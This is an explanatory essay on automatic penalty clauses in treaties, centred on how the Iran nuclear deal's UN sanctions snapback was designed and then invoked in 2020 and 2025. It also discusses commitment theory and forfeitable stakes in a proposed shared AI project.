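# Automatic forfeiture triggers in international agreements, from sanctions snapback to stakes in a shared AI project

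## What an automatic forfeiture trigger is and which decisions it removes

An automatic forfeiture trigger is a clause under which a party that breaks an agreement loses something of value without anyone having to make a new decision to punish it. Under most international agreements, a breach gives the other parties the option to meet, argue about what happened, and seek enough votes to impose a penalty. If they do nothing, the offender keeps everything it had. Under an automatic clause, the penalty takes effect unless the offender's supporters find enough votes to stop it. The best-known example is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

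The *stake* is whatever a party stands to lose, such as money, votes, shares or access to a facility. The *holder* is whoever has legal or physical control of the stake when a breach occurs. This may be its owner, a rival party to the agreement, or a third party such as a bank. The *trigger* is the event that starts the penalty under the agreement. *Forfeiture* is a permanent loss, as when a party's shares pass to someone else. *Suspension* is a loss that someone can undo, as when a state remains a member but cannot vote until its voting rights are restored.

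### Why discretion weakens a threat

The case for taking the decision to punish away from people goes back to the economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He considered threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Such a threat is useful only if it deters the other side. If it fails, punishment can no longer prevent the act, and both sides would prefer to let the matter drop. The other side can foresee this, so it discounts the threat from the start. Schelling's remedy was to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" and to attach the penalty to acts that anyone can observe. His example of a failure to do this came from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the postwar aid programme for Europe, announced that countries with sound policies would get larger allotments and the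 rest smaller ones. The agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling therefore judged the allotment plan implausible.

Governments also hold back from punishing an offender because cutting off trade hurts their own exporters. The legal scholar Guzman contrasts sanctions for breaking a treaty, which almost always leave the parties worse off taken together, with damages in domestic contract law, which simply move money from one party to the other. Forfeiture of money or shares is closer to contract damages, which is part of its appeal. Where a penalty needs consensus, one government that likes the offender, or needs it for something else, can also block it.

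Discretionary threats can still be credible. Schelling pointed out that a party that expects many future dealings may punish one breach to make its next threat believable. But the strength of that motive depends on what else the two governments are negotiating.

Some scholars doubt that enforcement matters much. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs reports the view of what he calls the managerial school, that states rarely defy a treaty on purpose and that most violations come from vague wording or a government's inability to comply. That may well be right for many treaties. It is less convincing where cheating would bring a large, quick advantage, and those are the agreements for which anyone would bother to draft a forfeiture clause. Still, the possibility of unintended violations is a good reason to include a *cure period*, during which a party can correct an honest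 lapse before it loses anything.

A state might accept such a clause because it could then secure agreements that others would otherwise refuse. Schelling illustrated this with a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. The right looks like a pure burden once a lawsuit arrives, but nobody would have lent the company money without it.

### Pledges and the parties that hold them

"Credible Commitments" (1983), by the economist Williamson, applied similar reasoning to trade between firms that cannot rely on the courts. One firm gives the other a hostage, meaning anything it would hate to lose. His book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) works the model out in full. Suppose a supplier must spend $10 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and then $30 to make the item if the buyer doesn't cancel. The buyer orders before learning what the item is worth to it, which is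 equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100, and may cancel once it knows. With no hostage, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time at that price. If the buyer pledges $10, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels, the supplier can break even at $40. The buyer then cancels exactly when the item is worth less than the $30 it would cost to make, and ends up $2 better off on average.

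The arithmetic works only if the hostage changes hands when the buyer cancels and at no other time. One set of exam notes on Williamson's article leaves out the argument because a holder will execute or return the hostage according to what suits it at the time. That dismisses Williamson too quickly, since his book goes on to discuss holders who misbehave, but the difficulty does lie in the holder's discretion. A holder can spare a party that broke the agreement or seize the stake of one that kept it.

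Sparing has a long history. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how John Marshal, a minor baron, held Newbury Castle against King Stephen in the twelfth-century English civil war. John promised to surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and gave the king his son William as a hostage. He used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had the means to make more sons. Stephen let William live, because killing him would no longer have won the castle and because he had come to like him. The story comes from a biography of William and may be embellished, but the outcome was normal for the period. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, found that parties often violated agreements backed by hostages and that executions were rare. Still, the historian Weikert notes that some holders killed,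 starved or mutilated their hostages, so a father could not count on mercy.

Wrongful seizure is the more likely failure when the stake is valuable to its holder. In another of Friedman's examples, a buyer of rice pays a deposit to show that he will accept delivery. This gives the seller a new reason to cheat, since he can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. Williamson describes subtler methods. A supplier may follow the letter of the contract but withhold information or cooperation that the buyer needs, provoke a cancellation, and keep the pledge. Both writers recommend pledging something that the giver values and the holder has no use for. Friedman suggests an eldest son. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one, because the holder is less likely to want to keep her.

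A stake that nobody would want to steal does nothing to make good the damage from a breach. It may also weaken trust, since Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, reviews laboratory experiments in which people were markedly readier to trust and cooperate when a lost pledge went to the injured party as compensation. The holder may also seize a stake because it sincerely but wrongly believes a breach took place. The innocent party loses just as much from such a *false alarm* as from a dishonest seizure.

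The likely failure depends on who holds the stake. An owner that keeps its own stake, for example as a promise to pay from its treasury, will never seize it wrongly but will nearly always fail to give it up after a breach. A rival may be tempted to seize the stake without a breach because it wants the money, or to overlook a real breach because taking the money would invite reprisals or spoil another deal. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, ancient governments of roughly equal power secured agreements by exchanging hostages, so that each had something to lose if it mistreated those it held. Rome seldom acknowledged an equal, and there are few such exchanges in its history.

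Drafters choose a bank or a neutral government because it has no direct interest in the quarrel, but the parties can still bargain with it. Schelling imagines a house buyer who binds himself by betting with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Instead of giving in, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to call off the bet. After a treaty breach, the offender and its victims might both ask the bank to call off the forfeiture, because by then both may prefer a settlement. Schelling mentions two ways to make this harder. The buyer could place bets with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much, or he could use an institution, which Schelling only imagined, whose success depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

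### The five decisions

A lasting penalty for a breach requires five decisions: finding the breach, starting the process, approving the penalty, carrying it out, and keeping it in force. An invented case shows how each can go wrong. Three coastal states, Ardal, Brenna and Corvia, agree to keep their trawlers out of a shared spawning ground every spring. Each deposits $50 million with a bank in a fourth country.

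Suppose Corvia's trawlers enter the prohibited waters. Under an ordinary clause, a joint committee must first decide whether this was a breach, and Corvia's delegate argues that the boats were sheltering from a storm. If the committee finds a breach, one of the other states must lodge a complaint. Ardal buys its gas from Corvia and would rather not complain, so Brenna does. Ardal and Brenna must then approve the penalty together, and Brenna has to work hard to persuade Ardal. The bank must act on their instruction, and its own government may want a say. If the penalty is only a freeze on the deposit, Ardal and Brenna must renew it the following year, when a likeable new fisheries minister in Corvia may make them reluctant to do so.

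So the three states rewrite the clause.

| Decision | Rewritten clause | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the breach | A trawler's transponder inside the ground for more than 48 hours counts as a breach, whatever the reason | An inspector reads the log and certifies that it is genuine |
| Starting the process | The certificate starts a 30-day clock, and no state has to complain | Nothing, once the inspector has signed |
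| Approving the penalty | The penalty takes effect on day 30 | Ardal and Brenna can stop it if both vote to do so |
| Carrying it out | The bank pays Corvia's deposit to Ardal and Brenna | The bank can refuse, or a court or government can order it to |
| Keeping it in force | The payment is final, so nobody has to renew it | Ardal and Brenna can choose to give the money back |

Most people would call this clause automatic. It removes the decisions to start the process and to renew the penalty. It also replaces approval with a *reversed default*, meaning the penalty takes effect unless a stated majority votes to stop it. Ardal can now stay on good terms with its gas supplier by doing nothing while the penalty takes effect. The other decisions remain in a smaller form, since someone still has to read the log and someone still has to move the money, and Corvia will try to influence those two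 people. Corvia also has a fair grievance, because a boat with a dead engine could cost it $50 million. Ardal and Brenna receive the money, so they too have a motive to pressure the inspector.

The power to stop a penalty does not guarantee protection against a false alarm. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted the machine. Brenna and Ardal would have thirty days for diplomacy, but they would also have to want to use them, and they would receive $50 million if they did not.

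A penalty can work without any of the five decisions. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house close to a new job. If he soon leaves for an employer in a distant city, he pays to move and loses the friends he has made, and nobody has to establish a breach or collect anything. States seldom have such a stake to offer, and trying to build one out of machinery can be frightening. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Dead Hand system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were out of action, and which left little chance of calling the launch off. Treaty drafters therefore mostly remove some of the five decisions and choose carefully who makes the rest.

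In a shared AI project, several states would jointly own and govern the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, for example, members buy equity and vote in proportion to it, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Each founding member also receives part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. Could drafters make a member's stake forfeitable, so that a state that broke the rules would lose its shares, votes or access even if it objected at the time?

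## How the Iran snapback clause was built

In the nuclear talks with Iran, Western governments wanted a penalty that would take effect even if Russia and China objected. Russia and China could both veto resolutions of the United Nations Security Council, and neither liked automatic sanctions. The talks ended on 14 July 2015 with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement between Iran, the European Union and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six days later the Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which reproduces the whole agreement as an annex. The snapback clause is in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA and paragraphs 10 to 13 of the resolution.

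Iran promised to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep its stockpile under 300 kilograms. At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), where all fifteen members voted for the resolution, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said Iran would need a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed Iran's first steps, the Council would end seven earlier resolutions, and the European Union and the United States would lift their main nuclear-related economic sanctions. This relief was Iran's stake, and the world's other governments held it, since each controlled what its own banks and firms could sell to Iran.

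### The fear of a veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Once the Council had ended its sanctions, Russia or China alone could have blocked their return. Power, with the two countries' recent vetoes over Syria in mind, said in May 2015 that Washington wanted a way to restore sanctions without Russian or Chinese support, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015). The same report describes the opposite worry in Moscow, Beijing and Tehran, that a Republican president elected in 2016 might force the sanctions back alone. Also in May 2015, the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, was still ruling out "automaticity" of any kind, according to Sherman in *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions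 'Snap-Back' Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*, though he voted for it in July.

Russian and Iranian negotiators of the 2015 deal now dispute who was responsible for the snapback clause. In October 2025 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called it a "legal trap" that Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, had settled directly with the American secretary of state, John Kerry. Zarif replied that Kerry had earlier offered a worse arrangement, which would have suspended the UN resolutions for six months at a time, and had told him that this idea was Lavrov's. The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025) reports both versions, and NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov* adds that Zarif also blamed France.

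If each renewal under the six-month plan had needed an ordinary resolution, one veto could have ended sanctions relief at any renewal without anyone accusing Iran of anything. Under the clause the parties adopted, someone had to complain before the relief could end.

### From a complaint to the return of sanctions

A complaint starts in the Joint Commission, where each of the eight participants has one representative. If the commission doesn't resolve it in fifteen days, any participant can refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another fifteen. Either side of the dispute can also ask for a three-person advisory board, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The board gives a non-binding opinion within fifteen days, and the commission then has up to five days to consider it. If the complainant is still dissatisfied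 and regards the matter as "significant non-performance", it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

The notification starts a separate thirty-day period. The timetable below assumes that nobody extends a deadline and that the complainant notifies the Council as soon as it can.

| Day | Step | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission | JCPOA, paragraph 36 |
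| 15 | The complaint passes to ministers, the advisory board or both | JCPOA, paragraph 36 |
| 30 | It returns to the Joint Commission | JCPOA, paragraph 36 |
| 35 | The complainant notifies the Security Council | JCPOA, paragraph 36; resolution, paragraph 11 |
| 45 | If no member has submitted a draft resolution to continue the relief, the Council's president must submit one | Resolution, paragraph 11 |
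| 65 | Last day for the vote | Resolution, paragraph 11 |
| Midnight GMT after day 65 | Six of the seven old resolutions apply again, unless the Council has voted to continue the relief | Resolution, paragraph 12 |

Richard Nephew, who had been the lead sanctions expert on the American negotiating team, told senators in *Sanctions and the JCPOA* (Nephew, 2015) that the process would take perhaps 80 days. The periods in the agreement add up to 65 days, though the participants could lengthen the first two by consensus. Nephew thought even 80 days was acceptable, because Iran would need a year to produce the material for a bomb. If inspectors caught Iran much less than a year from a bomb, he expected governments to consider force, since sanctions would work too slowly.

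The Joint Commission is a weak filter for disputes, although Churkin told the Council it would be a "reliable filter". The other participants can talk to the complainant for 35 days, but they cannot extend the talks without its consent, and they cannot dismiss the complaint. The JCPOA and the resolution are also poorly aligned. Under the JCPOA, a complainant is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, while the resolution only "encourages" participants to use that process and attaches no such condition to a notification. In 2025 Russia argued that France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had skipped the dispute process.

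### Why one veto brings the sanctions back

Suppose France believes that Iran is cheating and Russia disagrees. Under the Council's ordinary procedure, France would propose new sanctions, Russia would veto them, and Iran would keep its sanctions relief. Under paragraph 11, the Council votes instead on whether to *continue* the relief. Russia votes yes, but France vetoes the draft, so the Council adopts nothing and paragraph 12 restores the sanctions. Russia can't use its own veto to prevent this, because vetoing the draft would also end the relief.

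Nephew later wrote for the Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) that the negotiators had "enlisted rather than sidestepped" the veto. The permanent members formally kept their veto, which probably made the clause easier for Russia and China to accept, but on this question they could use it only to restore sanctions.

The relief can also end without a veto. A draft resolution to continue it fails with eight votes in favour, even if every other member abstains. If the Council never votes, the relief still ends, because paragraph 12 depends only on whether the Council has adopted such a resolution.

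A country that could start the process could not always guarantee the result. Germany could notify the Council, but it has no permanent seat and therefore no veto. To bring the sanctions back, it would have needed France, the United Kingdom or the United States to cast a veto, or enough members to withhold their votes.

The complainant also has a strong bargaining position during the thirty days. Paragraph 12 restores the sanctions "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", so the Council could agree on a milder response, such as restoring some sanctions and setting Iran a deadline to comply. Levine (2015), in *The Truth about Enforcing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*, expected hesitant governments to seek such a compromise with the United States, which could veto any version it disliked and let the full sanctions return. Under paragraph 13, the complainant can also keep the sanctions relief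 in place by telling the Council that Iran has resolved the issue, so Iran has a kind of cure period in which its accuser decides whether the problem is fixed.

According to Nephew, nobody in the negotiations was entirely comfortable with giving one member so much power. In 2020, the United States tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal, and Nephew conceded that year that the doubters had been right.

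### What governments still had to decide

The clause removes one of the five decisions, approval, and lets each participant decide separately whether there has been a breach and whether to start the process. Paragraph 11 requires only that a "JCPOA participant State" notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance, a phrase that neither text defines. The IAEA must report its concerns to the Council, but a participant can act without a finding from the agency. The Council says it intends to consider the views of the states involved and of any advisory board, but an opinion in Iran's favour would not stop the thirty days from running.

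Western negotiators feared above all that Iran would cheat and Russia would protect it, and the clause's wording guards against that very well. But it offers almost no protection against a mistaken or dishonest complaint, which, when backed by one veto, restores the sanctions just as a true one does.

The word "State" excludes the European Union, which is a participant but not a state. Paragraph 10 lists the participants by name, including the United States, and no provision covers a participant that withdraws. The United States relied on that gap when it tried to trigger snapback in 2020.

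Snapback would restore more than sanctions. The six old resolutions also ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the JCPOA allowed limited enrichment. The resolutions would return in full, including restrictions that the new resolution had since let lapse, such as the arms embargo and the ban on missile and drone transfers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A breach late in the deal could therefore take away more freedom than Iran had gained at the start.

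Under paragraph 14, the returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the date of return, and paragraph 15 protects firms from punishment for business that was lawful at the time. Without such promises, few companies would have risked a long contract in Iran, and sanctions relief would have been worth less to Iran. The protection also weakens the penalty, since on the face of the text a firm could still sign a contract during the thirty days after a notification. However, the contract must be consistent with the JCPOA, the new resolution and "the previous resolutions". That last condition seems to withhold protection from deals that the old sanctions prohibited, and a cautious bank would probably read it that way.

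Every member of the United Nations has a legal duty to apply the restored sanctions, but each must instruct its own customs officers, ports and banks to do so. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association points out that the Council has little leverage over a state that refuses. Sanctions also need a committee to run them and experts to investigate evasion. Nephew warned in his 2020 commentary that governments that reject a snapback can refuse to support the experts and withhold their consent in the committee. Russia and China therefore had a good deal of influence over whether the sanctions had any effect, even though they could not veto their return.

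Keeping the penalty in force requires no renewal vote. The reversed default works only once, after which the Council's ordinary rules apply again. Lifting the restored sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Zarif has said, according to Iran International, that the design stopped any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. He is right about blocking, but a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back and then to keep them in place indefinitely. The penalty therefore falls somewhere between suspension and forfeiture, since Iran could in principle recover what it lost, but only with the consent of the state that took it away. In practice, keeping the penalty in force also depends on governments continuing to refuse Iranian business year after year.

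Under paragraph 8, the snapback clause would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025, ten years after the JCPOA came into effect. After that, none of the old resolutions could return under it. Paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the old provisions "have been applied" again by then, so a complaint still in progress would not have been enough. Because of the thirty-day wait, the last useful date for a notification was about the middle of September 2025. A government that preferred to hold the threat in reserve would have to act by then or lose the option.

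### What Iran could do in return

Iran had the same formal right to complain as the other parties, and complaints about sanctions relief had an additional stage, a working group with thirty days to settle the matter. But within days of the agreement, Andrea Berger pointed out in *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that Iran would be unlikely to take a dispute to the Council. If the United States broke its promises and Iran notified the Council, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran, and an American veto would restore the sanctions. No provision took money, votes or anything else from a Western government that broke the deal.

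Iran's remedy was to stop carrying out its commitments, which paragraph 36 allowed any participant to do if its complaint remained unresolved. Iran also declared that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop, and both texts record the declaration. Dubowitz (2015), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal and its Impact on Terrorism Financing*, called this a "nuclear snapback". He told a House task force that it would make governments, especially European ones, afraid to restore sanctions for anything but the most severe violations.

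Levine answered that the agreement only noted Iran's threat and did not entitle Iran to carry it out. He also listed smaller penalties, such as suspending joint nuclear projects or restoring some national sanctions. His reading of the text is sound where Iran has broken the deal, but it only partly answers Dubowitz. A European minister deciding whether to notify the Council would care about what Iran was likely to do next, whether or not it had a right to do it. Smaller penalties help with small breaches, but each requires the kind of new decision that the snapback was meant to avoid.

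In its statement on the day of the vote, published by Iran Watch as *Iran Statement Following UNSC Resolution 2231 Endorsing JCPOA* (2015), Iran also threatened to reconsider its cooperation with the IAEA if the Council's sanctions returned. A government that used the clause therefore risked losing the inspectors it relied on to tell whether Iran was building a bomb.

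## What happened when the Iran snapback was invoked in 2020 and 2025

Governments have invoked the snapback clause twice. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other government ignored the attempt. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) invoked it in 2025 while they were still participants, and the United Nations restored its sanctions list. Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never legally returned.

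### The American attempt of 2020

*The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* (Weller 2020) reports that Iran was keeping its commitments when President Trump left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Trump restored American sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and eleven of the fifteen members abstained. On 20 August the United States invoked the snapback clause by notifying the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

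The United States claimed standing as a participant because paragraph 10 of the resolution still listed it by name. The administration added in its legal memorandum that the JCPOA was not a binding agreement, so leaving it had broken no legal duty and could not have taken away the United States' right to use the clause.

Weller answers that the snapback is meant to enforce the deal and is "not a tool to destroy it from the outside". He also thinks the American promises arguably gained legal force once Iran had relied on them. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020), more than twenty international lawyers argued from the text that the United States had become a participant by its own choice, and that the resolution merely attached rights to that status. Trump's withdrawal order was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA",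 and American officials had attended no meetings under the deal since. Even John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the withdrawal, called the American claim "legally incorrect".

The wording of paragraph 10 alone allows the American reading, but that reading would let a government drop all its duties under an agreement and still keep the power to end it. It seems unlikely that Russia, China or Iran knowingly agreed to that.

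The United States could have vetoed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so thirteen of the Council's fifteen members instead wrote to its president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, to reject the notification. Djani said he was "not in the position to take further action", and because there was no vote, the United States had nothing to veto. On 19 September the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared that the sanctions had returned. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had begun, as *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021) recounts. The arms embargo lapsed on schedule in October.

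The clause gave nobody the job of deciding whether a complainant had standing, so each government decided for itself. Because sanctions work only if governments apply them, the majority's view prevailed in practice. Weller points out that the United States could easily have ended the deal if it had stayed in and used the clause. A drafter could avoid most of this trouble by adding one sentence that ends a party's standing on the day it withdraws and another that names the official who checks whether a complainant has standing.

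### How the expiry date forced a decision in 2025

By 2025 Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. Several hundred kilograms were at 60% purity, a short technical step from weapons grade. The E3 had opened the JCPOA's dispute process in 2020 but had not followed it through. For years they could delay invoking snapback and still threaten to use it, but the snapback clause would expire on 18 October 2025.

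Kelsey Davenport described the E3's dilemma in her interview with Just Security. If the E3 did nothing, they would lose the snapback clause. The Security Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran later unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon, since Russia and China had not even condemned Iran's violations of its inspection agreement. If the E3 invoked the clause, Iran might retaliate by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The timing was also poor for diplomacy, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June and Iran had responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

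The E3 offered to support a six-month extension of the resolution if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Diplomats from both sides met in Geneva on 25 August but did not reach agreement (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). Three days later the E3 notified the Council, "each acting individually in our national capacity" (E3, 2025). They presumably chose that wording so that an objection to one country's standing would not invalidate the other two notifications.

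On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. The agreement did not satisfy the E3. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from late September, the agreement set Iran no deadlines, and nobody could have verified its implementation before the thirty days ran out.

On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, South Korea's ambassador says he abstained to encourage further diplomacy, although his abstention also helped the draft fail.

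Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of their own. An early Russian draft would also have stopped the Council from considering Iran's compliance during those months, which would have prevented the E3 from using the snapback clause. Russia and China dropped that passage, but their text still required no concessions from Iran. It failed on 26 September by the same margin, four votes to nine. France's ambassador complained that Iran would not say where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that he and the French had made progress on a compromise but that France could not get American approval for it.

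Both camps had proposed six more months but could not agree on what Iran should do in return. The E3 had less reason to give way, because sanctions would return if there was no agreement. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

The E3 acted after years of delay because of the expiry date, which also meant that they acted two months after a war. The date made the vote on 19 September more consequential too because, as the British ambassador told the Council, a decision to continue the relief would have ended the six old resolutions permanently. The Council could have kept the threat of snapback only by adopting an extension, which any permanent member could veto.

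Iran had a reason to keep the E3 talking past the middle of September, when it would be too late for them to use the clause. The E3 guarded against this by announcing weeks in advance that they would act at the end of August. A drafter could instead make the expiry depend on a finding that the party has complied. The party would then have less reason to wait, but it could never be sure its obligations would end.

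### Was the notification valid?

Iran, Russia and China called the notification "null and void" in a joint letter of 2 September 2025. Their most technical complaint was that the E3 had skipped the dispute process. According to Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran*, the E3 opened that process in 2020, but the Joint Commission never convened and the later steps never took place. Sedehi argues that the Council's thirty-day procedure should come only after those steps, because the JCPOA is an annex to the resolution. The E3 had themselves told Iran that it could not cut back its commitments without exhausting the same process.

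The British ambassador replied that the resolution requires only a notification, and the wording favours her reading. But the E3's earlier position is awkward for them, and Weller wrote in 2020 that a complainant must at least attempt the process first.

Iran also accused the E3 of bad faith for continuing with snapback after the Cairo agreement. Russia told the Council that Iran had made serious progress on the E3's three conditions, while the E3 said Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because much of the bargaining was private and neither side published the Cairo text. Araghchi and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, described its contents somewhat differently. But the agreement's lack of deadlines supports the E3's view that it was too weak.

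The remaining objection was that the E3 had not met their own obligations. They had promised to make sanctions relief usable, but Iran saw little of the promised trade after 2018, and the E3 had kept some national sanctions in place. Iran, Russia and China quoted a passage from the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, under which a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it derives from the relationship. The lawyers who opposed the American claim in 2020 had quoted the same passage.

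Sedehi notes that the court has repeatedly declined to dismiss claims at the outset over the claimant's own misconduct, though it has left room for that argument at a later stage. The E3 also have a stronger case than the United States did, because they never left the deal. If any breach by a complainant cancelled its standing, most long-lived agreements would eventually have no party left that could complain. On balance, the E3 have the stronger legal argument, but by a smaller margin than their statements suggest.

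Neither the JCPOA nor the resolution gave a court the power to settle such disputes, so UN officials had to take a position. In 2020 Guterres declined to act. In 2025 the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, treated the sanctions as back in force and restored the sanctions committee's website. Russia objected that the staff should not take sides while the Council disagreed. The E3 had a stronger claim to be participants than the United States had in 2020, but political support probably mattered too. Only the Dominican Republic backed the United States in 2020, while nine of the fifteen Council members voted against continuing the sanctions relief in 2025.

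On 18 October 2025, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with the old sanctions. The E3 and the United States answered that only the provisions suspending the sanctions had lapsed.

### Enforcement without a working committee

The old resolutions returned in their earlier form, so enforcement again depended on Russian and Chinese cooperation. The 1737 Committee, which the Council created in 2006 to oversee the sanctions, has the same fifteen members as the Council and decides by consensus. A proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days, and members must all agree even on a meeting's agenda.

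Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the deadlock. The committee had no chair. In April 2026 China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN's candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. Western members could still get the Council to discuss the committee's work, because no member can veto a procedural vote. At one such meeting in June, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

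In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that this was the first referral in twenty years. China and Russia continued to reject the UN sanctions committee's legitimacy even after this formal finding against Iran, which the snapback had never required.

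Unlike the sanctions, the panel's mandate needed renewal to continue past 26 September 2026. On 17 September, the United States proposed extending it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had had no panel since the sanctions returned a year earlier, because its members could not reach the consensus needed to appoint one.

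| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2020 | Prolong the arms embargo | 2 | 2 | 11 | Failed, and the embargo lapsed |
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, and sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, and sanctions returned |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, and the meeting went ahead |
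| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed, and the mandate ended |

Russia and China were in the minority in every Security Council vote from September 2025 onwards. Their vetoes could not stop sanctions from returning in 2025, because the sanctions would return unless the Council acted. A year later, a single veto was enough to end the panel, which needed Council action to continue.

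After the vote the United States said it would focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps need the same consensus. Governments could also work outside the Council, as several did after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible team including the E3 and the United States. By 1 October Washington was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a body could publish evidence, but Russia and China could ignore it.

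Legally, the clause did what its designers most wanted. It restored the sanctions in 2025, when Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed new ones under the ordinary procedure, however many members supported them. But the clause protected only the return of the sanctions from a veto. In September 2025 the sanctions analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could re-create the panel of experts, and they could not. That test is severe, because governments that accept the sanctions can apply them without a panel, but the panel is the part of the penalty that the clause left open to a veto.

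### What the snapback changed

The 2025 snapback had its clearest effects in European law. The UN reissued its list of sanctioned people and companies on 28 September 2025, and the European Union quickly issued regulations to apply the restored measures, according to Iran Watch (2025). The United Kingdom maintained a year later that all six resolutions, including their arms embargo, were binding. In 2020, by contrast, an EU law forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions the United States had restored on its own.

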